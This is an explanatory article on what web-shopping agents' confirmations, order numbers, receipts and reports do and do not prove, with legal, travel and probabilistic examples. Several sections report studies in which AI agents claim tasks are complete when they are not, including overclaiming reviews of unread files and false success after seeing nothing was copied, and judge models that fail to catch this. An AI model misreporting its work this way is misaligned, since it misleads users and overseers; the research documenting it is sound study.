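# What transaction confirmations from web agents do and do not establish

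## What a confirmation is and who issues it

A web agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on websites by reading pages, clicking, and filling in and submitting forms. Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots, both launched in September 2026, are web agents that shop and make bookings for members of the public. After buying something, an agent normally tells its user and points to a success page, order number, receipt or email. Each of these is a confirmation, meaning any message from the seller's side that a transaction went through.

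Readers can easily take one confirmation to mean four things: that an order exists, that it matches what the user asked for, that the user consented to it, and that somebody has checked it. These claims are independent. An order can exist but be for the wrong size, or be for the right size at a price the user never agreed to. Which claims a confirmation supports depends on who produced it and from what data, as the following example of a purchase shows from start to finish.

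### From the instruction to the order record

Suppose a user gives a web agent the instruction "Order black running shoes in size 9 for my sister, under $100 with delivery, to reach her by Friday." The instruction contains several conditions, or requirements that one can check separately: the colour, the size, the recipient, the total price and the delivery date. Other conditions are unstated but plainly meant, such as ordering only one pair.

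The agent first has to interpret the instruction, including whether size 9 is a US or a British size and which address in the user's account is the sister's. The seller takes no part in this step and, in an ordinary web purchase, never receives the instruction. The agent then picks a product, colour and size from the shop's menus, sets the quantity and chooses a delivery method. Many of these fields have default values when the page loads, so part of the order may come from the shop's settings rather than from a choice by the user or the agent.

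Shopping sites usually show a review page before the buyer places an order. The regulator Consumer Protection BC tells shoppers in British Columbia to check that page for a detailed description of the goods, the currency, the delivery details and the refund policy, and to correct any mistakes, such as an item unknowingly added to the cart three times. In the European Union, according to EU Monitor, an online contract must explain how consumers can find and correct typing errors before they order. Such rules assume that the buyer reads the page, but when a web agent does the buying, the agent reads it instead unless it stops to ask the user. Reuters' *Can an AI shopping assistant make Santa's job easier?* (2026) describes a test in which Muse sought approval before completing each purchase.

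Submitting the form sends the seller's server values such as a product code, a quantity, an address, a delivery option and payment details. Some retailers also build connectors, which are software bridges that agents can buy through, and these send the same kind of values. The server checks that it can process the values. The product must exist and be in stock, and the address must have a postcode. If the values pass, the seller's system creates an order record containing them, the price, the tax, the time and an order number. A transaction is completed once the system has accepted and recorded it in this way. The record shows the size the agent selected, even if the user wanted a different one.

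To take payment, the seller's payment processor asks the bank that issued the card to approve a sum, and the bank decides based on the account and its own fraud rules. The bank does not have the buyer's instruction to the agent, and it usually does not know what is in the basket. Its approval, called the authorisation, reserves the money, and the charge that takes the money may follow later. Some shops obtain the authorisation before they create the order record and others afterwards. The bank can also refuse a purchase that the buyer wants. Marketing Brew's *What happened when an agency gave AI agents access* describes a trial around Black Friday in which the advertising agency Dentsu gave Muse and Dots a credit card. The bank flagged four transactions as possible fraud, and Dentsu had to clear them by hand.

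### The messages that come back

The success page is what the server sends to the browser after processing the form. It typically thanks the buyer and gives an order number, sometimes with a summary of the basket. It is the first confirmation a web agent sees, and the agent often stops there. The page is evidence that the site reached its final step, but much of its text is the same for every buyer, and a fault can display that text when no order exists.

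A seller's system assigns an order number to a new record, so the number is evidence that the system created one. The number is mainly useful for finding that record later, and the jeweller Cartier asks customers to save theirs for future enquiries. In most shops the number itself doesn't show the size, recipient or price, so a user has to look up the record to see them. Amazon Global Store customers can do this on the "Your Orders" page, which shows the order information separately from the confirmation message.

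"Receipt" can mean two different documents. A payment receipt from a bank or payment processor shows that a sum was authorised or charged, with the merchant's name and the date, but often does not list the goods. A receipt from the shop may be much fuller. In British Columbia, according to Consumer Protection BC, it can serve as the buyer's copy of the contract, which the business should send within 15 days and which must include all the details of the order. The payment receipt is still useful because it shows where the money came from. Amazon's *Conditions of Use & Sale* (2025) for its British site allow the company to charge any other valid payment method on the account if the selected one fails. A user who told an agent to pay with a particular card therefore cannot infer from an order number that that card was charged.

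The confirmation email is usually the most informative of these messages. When it is sent, software fills a template with fields from the order record, such as the item, its variant, the quantity, the address and the total. If the email shows a size 8, the seller's system almost certainly holds an order for a size 8, which makes the email useful for finding mistakes. However, the email does not show whether the size is a mistake, because the order record does not include what the user wanted.

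The delivery date in such an email is a forecast. Amazon warns that its delivery estimates "are not guaranteed delivery times". In the Reuters test, Muse completed five purchases with instructions that everything arrive by 23 November. Two items arrived in time, two came a day late, and one had still not arrived when Reuters published its account on 30 November. No message issued on the day of purchase can therefore establish that the condition "to reach her by Friday" will be met.

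On a marketplace, the sender of the confirmation may not be the seller. Amazon records orders for third-party sellers' goods in its own system, but states that it is "neither the buyer nor the seller" of those goods and that the contract is solely between the buyer and the seller.

### Acknowledging an order and accepting it

Contract law treats an order as an offer to buy, which the seller may accept or decline, and many retailers write their terms so that the first email does neither. Under Amazon's UK conditions, the "Order Confirmation E-mail" acknowledges that Amazon has received the order and "does not confirm acceptance of your offer". Amazon accepts the offer when it dispatches the product and sends a second email confirming the dispatch. If an order ships in several packages, the customer may receive several dispatch emails, each of which concludes a separate contract for the goods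 it lists. The customer can cancel the order for a product free of charge until Amazon sends its dispatch email, except for some digital products.

The EU rule on electronic orders also concerns receipt. Article 11 of the E-Commerce Directive requires the provider to acknowledge receipt of an order "without undue delay and by electronic means", though businesses dealing with each other may agree otherwise (Arroyo Amayuelas, 2025, *EU Digital Law. Art 11 E-Commerce D. Placing of the order*). The directive treats an acknowledgement as received once the addressee can access it, so an email that sits unread in the user's inbox, or that only the agent has opened, can count as received. A seller can fulfil the duty to acknowledge with an automatic message sent seconds after the click, before any employee has looked at the order.

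Sellers carry out checks between acknowledgement and acceptance. Amazon verifies the price before it takes payment. If the correct price is higher than the one on the site, it may either ask the customer whether to go ahead or cancel the order. If an item is unavailable, it tells the customer and does not charge for it. Cartier runs credit, anti-fraud and security checks. These checks protect the seller against stock errors, pricing errors and bad payers, but they would not catch an order for the wrong size. The buyer has to check that the order matches what they wanted. Cartier's terms make the customer responsible for reviewing the acknowledgement on receipt and confirming that it accurately reflects the intended order.

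A pricing error in 2003 shows how large the gap between the two stages can be. On 19 March, Amazon's British site offered a Hewlett-Packard handheld computer, normally £275, for £7.32. Many people ordered one, including writers at the law firm Pinsent Masons. The next day Amazon notified the writers that it had cancelled their order and had taken no payment. An agent that placed the same order could have correctly reported it on 19 March, but Amazon would have cancelled it the next day.

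Some sellers accept an order before dispatch. The shoe company KEEN accepts an order by sending an acceptance email, usually at or shortly before dispatch. For customised products, it accepts earlier, with the email saying that the order is being processed. The sentence "we are processing your order" can therefore be a courtesy from one shop and a binding acceptance from another, and only the seller's terms show which. The difference affects the right to cancel and who bears the cost when an agent has ordered the wrong thing.

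### Booking references and ticket numbers

Air travel has a similar gap, with a separate number for each stage. A booking reference, usually six letters and digits, identifies a reservation, which is a record of the passengers' names and flights. The reservation system assigns the reference when it creates the record, which can happen before anyone has paid. A ticket number identifies the document that entitles a named passenger to fly. It normally has thirteen digits, the first three of which identify the issuing airline. The airline, or an agency on its behalf, issues the ticket in exchange for payment.

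A reservation without a ticket only holds a seat, and the airline will release the seat if the ticket isn't issued by a deadline. Travel agencies sometimes email the booking reference while ticketing is still pending, so a web agent that stops at this email has evidence of a reservation but not of a ticket. The email may also include the agency's own order number, which the airline may not recognise. A ticket number is better evidence than a booking reference that the passenger can travel, but neither shows that the date and the spelling of the name are what the user asked for, because both are issued for whatever details the agent entered.

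### The agent's report

The agent's report is its statement to the user that the task is done. A language model writes it from the material in its context at the end of the run, which includes the instruction, the pages the agent visited and the log of its actions. Because the agent is describing its own work and the seller has no part in writing the report, the report is not a confirmation, even if it repeats one word for word.

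An agent's report can mix details from the confirmation with details from the user's request. If an agent writes "I ordered the black shoes in size 9", the size may come from the confirmation email or from the user's own request a few thousand words earlier. The sentence looks the same either way, but in the second case it isn't evidence of what the seller will ship. A report that includes an order number is more useful because the user can look up the record, although the evidence is then the record rather than the report. A screenshot of the success page is a copy of a confirmation and is roughly as strong as evidence as the page itself.

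The agent's report is better than any confirmation for learning what happened before the order, because only the agent's side has that information. In the Reuters test, Muse tried three times to buy a $25.99 skincare set from the cosmetics chain Ulta, failed, and completed a purchase from Sephora instead. An order email from Sephora would not normally mention the failed attempts at Ulta, so a user who cared which shop was used would depend on the agent to report the change.

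### How much agents were buying in late 2026

It is hard to say how often agents' confirmed orders turn out to be wrong in ordinary use, because agents were placing few orders. *AI companies want agents to handle your everyday errands* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the most precise figures came from Uber's finance chief, Balaji Krishnamurthy, who spoke to analysts on 4 November 2026. In the week of Halloween, agents placed 500 Uber Eats orders and booked four rides, which is fewer than two in a million of Uber's 320 million trips and deliveries. DoorDash's chief executive spoke of "maybe several hundred orders in total" since the agents had started, and Airbnb's chief executive called the number of agent bookings immaterial compared with nearly half a million bookings a day.

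Such counts cover only the agents that a company recognises. Amazon's conditions require every agent to identify itself in each request and forbid it to imitate human typing, which suggests that agents are not always easy to spot. The true numbers may be somewhat higher, though only an enormous undercount would change the conclusion about Uber.

Surveys give larger figures because they count people rather than orders. In *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, Wahba (2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task and 23% trust it to handle transactions for them. Reuters cites a Salesforce report that 8% of US shoppers use agents for purchases, and a Global Payments report that 39% of shoppers in China have done so at least once. Some sellers keep agents out. United Airlines is restricting bookings by agents, partly because of the risk of "unintended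 purchases", according to Engadget's *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights*, while Southwest has built a plugin for booking through ChatGPT.

Public data on errors in real use are therefore scarce, and most of the available evidence comes from tests, some of them very small. Reuters made five purchases after reaching 11 dead ends when finalising orders, and Dentsu made 22 orders worth $1,845.64. *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) describes a trial by the card company Visa in which agents failed nearly half the time. Such a failure rate does not translate directly into a rate of wrong orders among confirmed ones, because an agent that gets stuck at the checkout also counts as a failure but leaves no confirmation.

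## Whether a confirmation shows that an order exists

At a minimum, a confirmation can establish that the seller's system has recorded a purchase, a change to a booking or a cancellation. Confirmations are better evidence for this than for any other claim, but an entry in the seller's own list of orders is far stronger evidence than a sentence in the agent's report.

### How directly each message depends on the stored order

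The most direct way to test whether an order exists is to look up its record in the shop's list of orders or on the airline's site. The page shows a copy of the record, and websites often reuse a copy for a while to save time. A new order may therefore be missing for a few moments, and a cancelled one may still appear.

A confirmation email with an order number and a list of items is unlikely to exist without an order, since its details normally come from the order record. But some systems send the email when they receive the request, and a later step such as payment or ticketing can then fail. A fraudster imitating the shop can also send a confirmation email, which matters when an agent searches the user's inbox for proof of purchase.

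A success page is only indirect evidence that the site's database contains the order. On many sites, when the buyer clicks the last button, a program already running in the browser sends the form to the server, waits for a reply and displays the thank-you message itself. The reply begins with a numeric status code, and 200 means that the server handled the request successfully. If the program checks only this code, it will display the message after any 200 reply, even if the database contains no order. An order number on the page is better evidence than thanks alone because the number normally comes from the server's reply, but a faulty reply can also include one.

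The agent's report is the least direct evidence that an order exists, because nothing ties its wording to the seller's database. It may be based only on the assumption that a click worked.

### What agents do when a website wrongly signals success

*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents notice when a success message is false. Its benchmark, BreakingWeb, has 519 pairs of tasks on seven websites that the researchers host, including imitations of Amazon, Booking, Gmail and the stockbroker Robinhood. An agent attempts each task once on the normal site and once on a site with a deliberate complication, such as a slow network, a decoy product or a false success message. The instruction, starting data and standard for success are the same both times.

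A program scores each run by comparing the site's database before and after, regardless of what the agent reports. The agent passes only if it made every required change and left all protected data alone. In one task, the agent has to put the cheapest item in the electronics category into the cart. To pass, it must leave exactly one unit of that product in the cart, add no other products, and make no changes to the saved addresses, payment methods or orders.

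The researchers ran six agents that receive each page as text, using Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. On the normal sites, these agents passed 33% to 72% of the tasks. The complications lowered their pass rates by an average of 22.9 percentage points.

One group of complications is fabricated successes, responses that indicate success although the server has changed nothing. Software between the browser and the database intercepts the agent's request, does not pass it on, and returns status code 200 with data formatted like a real result, such as a new cart entry. In some versions, the reply also makes the page display a green "Saved" banner. The software stops interfering after a set number of requests, so an agent that opens the cart, sees that it is empty and tries again can still complete the task.

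Agents failed 70% of the 504 runs that included a false success message. The failure rate ranged from 62% to 94% across models, and GPT-5.4-mini had the highest. The false message does not explain all of these failures, because the same six agents failed about 44% of the tasks on the normal sites and about 67% of all runs with complications. In an appendix comparison that better isolates the effect, the pass rate fell by 51.5 points when a silent failure was the only complication and by 4.8 points when decoys were the only complication. Yin and colleagues did not assign the complications to tasks at random, so they do not treat the difference as proof of cause. In a separate check with three of the agents, they raised the number of consecutive false successes from zero to three, and the pass rate fell with each increase.

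The agents failed in this way even though their standing instructions required them to verify that the task was complete before reporting to the user. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to return an item on the imitation of Amazon. It submitted the return, received the forged reply and declared the run finished at its fifth step, without checking the order's status. The same model passed this task on the normal site. A real customer would have a report of a completed return and might learn that it had not gone through only when the refund failed to arrive.

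In another run, the same model had to sell a user's worst-performing shares and buy more of the best-performing ones. The site first returned errors, then a forged reply that gave the order's status as "pending". Gemini reported that it had sold the first holding and that "both orders were successfully placed". The database contained no completed sale or purchase. A reader who noticed the word "pending" in the reply would have had a reason to look further.

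BreakingWeb reports that, across all kinds of complication, between 54% and 85% of the altered runs that agents declared finished had failed, depending on the model. This figure does not measure the share of reported orders that do not exist, because the failures include runs in which the agent made all the required changes but also altered something it should have left alone, as well as purchases of the wrong product. When Opus 4.7 had to order the best-value item among five-star kitchen goods, it chose a near-identical decoy, took it through checkout and described it to the user as the highest-rated. In such a case the shop does have an order, and a confirmation of it would be accurate.

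The same problem affects the finding that 75% of the six agents' failures were "belief failures", in which the agent declared the run finished although a required change was missing. An order for the decoy counts as a belief failure because the order for the right product is missing. Yin and colleagues also list "save drift" among the complications that call for checking. Their appendix lists it as a change made in the browser rather than on the server, but does not define it. Judging by the name, the site probably stores a value other than the one entered, which would produce a real record with the wrong contents.

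People coped with the complications much better than the agents did. Four research collaborators worked through 140 of the tasks on sites they had not designed. On their first attempts, they passed 76.4% of the tasks on normal sites and 66.4% with complications. When they repeated each task immediately, the figures were 80.7% and 75.0%. Where the complication mainly required checking the result, they passed 85% of the tasks, compared with 20% to 41% for the six agents, although the human figure comes from a small number of tasks. Complications slowed people only slightly, raising the median time for a first attempt from 76 to 82 seconds.

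BreakingWeb gives good evidence that agents often accept a false success message. It does not estimate how often real shops display one, because the researchers chose how many to plant. If false messages are rare in real shops, most success messages will still correspond to an order, even when the agent never checks.

### Claims of success at the end of failed runs

A study without planted faults gives a better idea of how often agents make false claims in ordinary work. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a benchmark in which language models act as customer-service agents for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. A simulated customer asks for, for example, a refund or a flight change, and the agent uses software tools to look up and edit the company's records. The transactions are similar to those web agents handle, but these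 agents work for the seller and do not operate websites, so the results apply to web agents only indirectly.

Advani looked for false success, meaning an agent's report of success that the state of the system contradicts. In 1,730 runs, the final state did not match what the task required. The agent claimed success, for example by stating that a refund had gone through, in 45% of these failures in airline tasks, 47% in retail tasks and 3% in telecom tasks. Across models, the share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

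Those percentages are shares of failed runs, but a user who reads a claim of success wants to know how often such claims are false. Advani counted 616 false successes and 8,146 successful runs. If every successful run ended with a claim of success, about 7% of all such claims were false, and between 11% and 12% of those in the airline and retail tasks. The true shares may be somewhat higher, because some successful runs may have ended without a clear claim and because Advani left out 361 failures with mixed or unclear wording. These estimates are still far below the 54% to 85% in BreakingWeb, where the agents had to deal with a complication in every altered run.

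Advani hypothesizes that the figure for telecom is low because of the customer's role. In those tasks the simulated customer can check the state independently, whereas in the airline and retail tasks only the agent can act on the records. If an agent wrongly claims that a repair has worked, the telecom customer may correct it. Telecom is the only one of the three domains with this arrangement, and it produced just 15 false successes.

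Advani's labelling of the runs limits what the figures can show about missing orders. Advani counted a failed run as a false success if the agent's last message contained a phrase from a list of success phrases and none from a list of failure phrases. Neither this test nor the failed end state shows whether the agent changed anything. Suppose a customer asks to exchange a white lamp for a black one, and the agent orders a green one and writes "your exchange has been processed". An exchange exists and the sentence is literally true, but the run would count as a false success. The list of success phrases also includes "has been", which can occur in a message about something else.

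A human reviewer agreed with 92 of 100 automatic labels of false success. The reviewer saw the full record of each run but was asked to classify the agent's closing behaviour, so the agreement does not distinguish runs where nothing happened from runs where the wrong thing happened. The 45% and 47% are best read as the share of failures that a customer would not have noticed from the agent's last message. The study does not measure the share in which no order, refund or booking change existed at all, which is probably lower.

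Advani repeated the analysis on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps for shopping, payments, music and email. Some agents write "success" or "fail" into a database when they stop, so the label does not depend on phrasing. In 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs with such an entry, the agent had written "success". The share was lowest, at 65.2%, in tasks using the benchmark's Amazon app. Runs with a false "success" tended to contain many requests that only read data, such as repeated lookups of payment cards or transactions. This suggests that agents often stopped before changing anything. However, the models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3, were old by late-2026 standards.

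### Whether another model can catch the false claims

A company could try to catch false successes with a judge, a language model that reads the record of an agent's run and classifies the task as a success or failure. Advani tested five judges using AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that a judge gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen false success than to a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.0.

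No judge scored above 0.640 under any of the prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached that score after Advani removed the agent's final message from the record. With the message left in, the same judge scored 0.576, or 0.632 when it was also given the full task specification. The judges tended to rate a run as completed when it contained confident statements of success, and such statements are what make a false success misleading.

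A much simpler program that looked for telling words and word pairs scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen before. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it found 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. Half of the runs it flagged were false alarms, and it did much worse when Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. Such a program can help a company decide which runs to inspect, but a user can check whether a particular order exists by looking it up.

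### Reports by newer models

The evidence on Claude and GPT models released since these experiments comes from tasks other than shopping. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5, three versions of GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6. Each model was given sets of files to review, such as a company's billing software that needed a security audit. The study compared each final response with the log of what the agent had opened.

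In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. Its final response was misleading in 80.4% of these incomplete runs. It claimed to have reviewed everything in about half of them and did not mention the unread files in roughly another quarter. Every model gave a misleading response in most of its incomplete runs, from 59% for Opus 5 to 96% for the luna version of GPT-5.6.

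The researchers made the reviews long because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. Buying a pair of shoes takes fewer steps and gives an agent less to skip, so these percentages can't be assumed to apply to purchases. They are still evidence that newer models' reports have not become reliable enough to replace a check. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward responses that look complete when the grader cannot tell whether the work was done, though they did not test this explanation.

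Delegating work to other agents did not make the reports more honest. When the researchers required six of the models to use subagents (helper agents that the main agent directs), the models read more of the files, but 83% to 100% of the reviews that remained incomplete were misleading, depending on the model. A shopping assistant that sends a helper to the checkout would likewise be reporting on steps it had not carried out itself.

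### What a look at the stored record adds

In *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026) compared several kinds of evidence on the same runs. They used a live file-storage service with sites run by different providers, and asked agents either to copy a file to a named site or to delete a file from every site. Seven models attempted each task eight times. The researchers checked each kind of evidence against the results of a separate program that monitored the stored data for 30 seconds. The table shows how often each kind would have led to the wrong conclusion when the researchers introduced no fault.

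| Evidence that the task was done | Copying: failures accepted (of 23) | Copying: successes not accepted (of 33) | Deletion: failures accepted (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | 21 | 9 | 12 |
| No errors from the service | 14 | 1 | 11 |
| A judge reading the agent's log and answer | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| One look at the stored data when the agent reports | 1 | 0 | 9 |

The agent's report was the weakest evidence that copying had succeeded, consistent with the ranking above. The absence of errors, which is roughly what a bare success page conveys, was somewhat better evidence, but 14 of the 23 failures also showed no errors. The judge accepted no failures, but only because it accepted so little. It rejected 20 of the 33 successful copies and all 40 successful deletions. Checking the stored data once almost always showed correctly whether copying had succeeded.

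A single check was much less reliable for deletions and would have missed 9 of the 16 failures. A deletion counted as successful only if the file's path was gone and no site still held any of its contents, and these changes can reach different sites at different times. A shop's order database may finish updating sooner than a storage network spread over several providers, but the result is still a reason to check a cancellation again later, especially when a booking site passes the request to a hotel or airline that has to act on it.

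An agent's statement that it has checked the result is also weaker evidence than it sounds. In 20 of the 21 false reports about copying, the agent had looked at something before it reported success. Six times it had seen that nothing was at the destination and reported success anyway. In other runs it took the fact that the copying job had been accepted as proof that the file had arrived, or mistook the total size of a folder for the size of the file. The corresponding mistakes in a shop would be taking "we have received your request" as proof of an order, or mistaking last month's purchase in the order list for today's.

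### When the seller's own assistant writes the message

Some sellers now let a language model write to customers, and a message from the seller can then be as unreliable as an agent's report. In August 2026, the travel blog View from the Wing (2026) relayed one passenger's account of such a case. She had used frequent-flyer miles to book a return trip from New York to Los Angeles with Delta Air Lines. She asked Delta Concierge, the AI assistant in the airline's app, to cancel only the outbound flight.

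According to the screenshots the passenger posted, Concierge replied that it had cancelled the outbound flight and that "your LAX to JFK flight remains booked". Delta's refund record listed both flights and showed a refund of all 32,400 miles and the $11.20 in taxes. The refund number field contained "null", a programming term for a missing value. The passenger wrote that customer service could not help and that a one-way ticket home would cost almost twice as much.

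A return trip can be a single ticket covering two flights, and the blog's author suspects that Concierge submitted a cancellation of the whole ticket, then described what the passenger had wanted. This explanation is a guess, and the story rests on one passenger's account. If the screenshots are genuine, Delta sent two contradictory confirmations of the same transaction. The refund record was probably more reliable, since its list of flights and amounts would normally come from the airline's ticketing data, while a language model composed the sentence in the chat. Looking up the return flight under her bookings would have been a better test than asking Concierge again.

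The case also shows that knowing a message came from the seller is not enough. A chat message in the airline's own app is a confirmation, just like an automatic email, but it may be no more closely tied to the stored booking than a web agent's report is. A customer can reasonably give more weight to a message with a fixed layout and specific fields, such as a ticket number for each flight, than to a fluent sentence in a chat.

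### Confirmations from an intermediary

A confirmation can also match one company's records when the company that has to provide the service has no record of the order. This happened before web agents were buying travel. The Boston Globe's *Expedia problem leads to a missed flight* describes a 2021 case in which a customer booked flights between Los Angeles and Philadelphia for her family through the travel site Expedia. When she later contacted Expedia to change the return flight, one of its agents made the new booking and sent her a confirmation with travel documents.

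When she tried to check in, the system told her to contact an agent. American Airlines then discovered that the family had no tickets. The airline said Expedia had never paid for the flight or completed the bookings. Expedia admitted the mistake, and the family paid $1,489 for seats on another airline. Expedia refused to refund the money until the newspaper's travel columnist stepped in.

The columnist blamed a fault in Expedia's automated systems, but he was inferring this from the correspondence. The documents were evidence of what had happened at Expedia, but they were misleading about American Airlines. An agent that had made the same change and relied on those documents to report it would have misled its user even if it had read them correctly. The customer could have discovered the problem weeks earlier by looking for ticket numbers on the airline's site. The same applies to hotel rooms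 and hire cars booked through a travel site, because the hotel or rental company has the record that matters when the customer arrives.

An order is less likely to get lost in an ordinary purchase from a shop, because there are fewer places where that can happen. An order number that opens a matching entry in the user's account is strong evidence that the order exists, and an automatic email from the shop's real address is nearly as strong. The four purchases that arrived in the Reuters test of Muse were certainly real orders. The agent's report alone is much weaker evidence, useful mainly for telling the user which shop to check and which order number to look for.

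## Why a completed order need not be a correct one

Once a user knows that an order exists, they still have to find out whether it is the order they asked for. An order is correct only if it meets every condition of the instruction. If the user asked for size 9 and the agent bought size 8, the result is a wrong but valid order, meaning one that the website accepts although it fails at least one condition. The shop confirms it exactly as it would have confirmed size 9. The general argument has three premises:

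1. A site issues a confirmation when an order passes the site's own checks.
2. Those checks test whether the order is valid, not whether it fits an instruction that the site never sees.
3. A wrong but valid order therefore gets a confirmation as readily as a correct one.

If the premises hold, the mere fact that a shop issued a confirmation makes it much less likely that no order exists, but it does not change the odds of a correct order relative to a wrong but valid one.

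### Why a site's checks miss the error

The first premise describes how shop software normally works. The false success messages in BreakingWeb are exceptions, but they appear when no order exists, so they don't help distinguish correct orders from incorrect ones.

Checks on stock, compulsory fields and payment compare each value with a rule or with data that the seller or the bank already holds. A travel site's check that a date is in the future does the same. An order for size 8 passes a shop's checks even if the customer wanted a different size, because the shop sells size 8 every day to other customers, for whom it is the right size.

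A real shop has a record of the final cart but not of what the customer wanted, so researchers who want to measure correctness have to supply that information themselves. Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde (2026), in *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification*, built a simulated shop with 10,000 products. Before each trial, their program draws up a hidden "target cart", a list of the products and quantities that a simulated customer wants. The agent learns about these only by talking with the customer. Afterwards, the program compares the final cart with the list and counts an exact success only if the items and quantities are identical. The list also allows a simple rule to distinguish missing items from unwanted ones.

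Examples from other kinds of software support the third premise, that errors can pass through checks. *GISAgentBench* (2026) tests agents on tasks in mapping software. When an agent specified a condition too loosely, the software usually returned a valid result that answered the wrong question, so these mistakes lowered accuracy without producing more error messages. In a purchasing task with a delivery deadline, described in *Anchor* (2026), GPT-5.5 noticed that a supplier would deliver late but created the purchase anyway, and the business software allowed it.

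The wrong value may also come from a tool rather than the agent's own choice. *RITE* (2026), a benchmark for e-commerce agents, gives each agent a plausible but incorrect business value partway through a task and lets it continue to a final answer. Suppose a lookup tool converts a British size to the wrong US size. The agent could then order the size the tool returned, and neither the tool nor the shop would report an error.

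### What a confirmation does to the odds

A likelihood ratio expresses how strongly a piece of evidence favours one claim over another. It is the probability of the evidence if the first claim is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Multiplying the odds before the evidence by this ratio gives the odds after it:

odds after the confirmation = odds before × P(confirmation if correct) ÷ P(confirmation if wrong but valid)

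The following figures are invented to show the calculation. An agent attempts 1,000 purchases, of which 800 end in a correct order, 150 in a wrong but valid order and 50 in no order. Confirmations appear for 99% of the orders, whether correct or wrong, and for 2% of the attempts that produce no order, because a fault displays a success page.

| Result of the attempt | Attempts | Share with a confirmation | Expected confirmations |
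|---|---|---|---|
| Correct order | 800 | 99% | 792 |
| Wrong but valid order | 150 | 99% | 148.5 |
| No order | 50 | 2% | 1 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 941.5 |

Before seeing a confirmation, the user can expect an attempt to be correct 80% of the time. Among attempts with a confirmation, 792 out of 941.5, or about 84%, are correct. The whole increase comes from ruling out nearly all of the failures. Even if a confirmation appeared for every order and never for a failure, the share would rise only to 84.2%, because the 150 wrong orders would still be confirmed.

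A confirmation does not help distinguish a correct order from a wrong one, because it appears 99% of the time in both cases. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the odds of a correct order against a wrong one stay at 800:150, or about 5.3:1. A confirmation is evidence that an order exists, since it appears only 2% of the time when there is no order. That likelihood ratio is 49.5, which raises the odds of a correct order against no order from 16:1 to 792:1.

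With a less reliable agent, a confirmation can look more informative about correctness than it is. Suppose that 400 attempts end in correct orders, 100 in wrong ones and 500 in no order, with the same confirmation rates. About 78% of confirmed attempts then end in correct orders, compared with 40% of all attempts, but one in five completed orders is still wrong, as before.

Coding agents provide an example of a check that barely moves the odds. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), agents ran tests on their own code before almost every submission. Of all submissions, 8.6% failed hidden tests of what the request required, compared with 8.3% of those that followed a passing test run. The odds that a submission was right rose only from about 10.6:1 to 11:1, because the agents "test what they wrote, not what was asked". A shopping agent makes the same mistake if it checks the shop's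 email only against the size it typed into the form.

### Checks that can catch a wrong order

Some checks do compare an entry with information from outside the order. A payment processor may compare the billing address with the one the bank has on file, and an airline may compare a passenger's details with a frequent-flyer account. These checks stop some wrong orders, so the third premise does not hold for every site and every error.

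In the invented example, suppose such checks stopped one in five of the wrong orders that would otherwise be confirmed. The expected number of wrong orders confirmed would fall from 148.5 to 118.8, and the likelihood ratio would rise to 1.25. About 87% of confirmed orders would then be correct, up from 84%, but more than one in ten would still be wrong.

A site's checks can also favour the wrong order. If the user wants a shoe in size 9, which has sold out, the site will reject the correct order but accept a mistaken one for size 8, which is still in stock. Any new confirmation for that shoe is then for a size the user didn't want. Similarly, a fraud check may flag a parcel going to the sister's address, as the user asked, but pass one mistakenly sent to the user's own home because that address matches the bank's records.

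A required field may lead an agent to make something up. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on everyday tasks on live websites. On the charity Make-A-Wish's site, one agent entered a phone number that was not in the user's data, and the language model judging the runs still passed the run. A site that requires a phone number can reject an empty field, but it normally cannot distinguish an invented number in the right format from a real one.

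### Whether agents that finish are more careful

Comparisons across agents give some evidence that an agent able to get through a difficult checkout is also likely to have chosen the right product. *ANCHOR* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents that is unrelated to the purchasing study with almost the same name, compared how often different systems completed their tasks with how well they followed detailed instructions. The rank correlation was 0.87, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

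Within a single system, finishing was a much poorer guide to correctness. Across 18 systems, completed runs met every item on the instruction checklist an average of only 1.74 percentage points more often than failed runs, and in five systems they did no better. The comparison may understate the benefit of finishing, because an agent that does very little can easily obey a list of prohibitions. It still suggests that completion is better evidence of which agent did the work than of whether that work was correct.

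The likelihood ratio already reflects differences between agents. Suppose a user does not know which of two agents placed an order. In 100 attempts, the better agent places 90 correct orders and 5 wrong ones, while the worse one places 40 correct and 30 wrong. A confirmation makes it somewhat more likely that the better agent placed the order. But if the shop confirms every order, the odds of a correct order against a wrong one are 130 to 35 both before and after the confirmation.

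Learning which agent placed the order would help far more. The odds that the order is right are 18 to 1 for the better agent and only 4 to 3 for the worse one. An agent's past record on similar purchases is therefore much better evidence that an order is right than the shop's confirmation.

### A confirmation's contents

The strict conclusion about the odds applies only to the fact that a confirmation was issued. The contents of the confirmation are separate evidence, which can be very strong. If a user asked for size 9 and the confirmation email lists size 8, the email shows that the order is wrong. An agent that reports only "your order is confirmed" and an order number tells the user that a confirmation was issued but leaves out the details that could reveal such an error.

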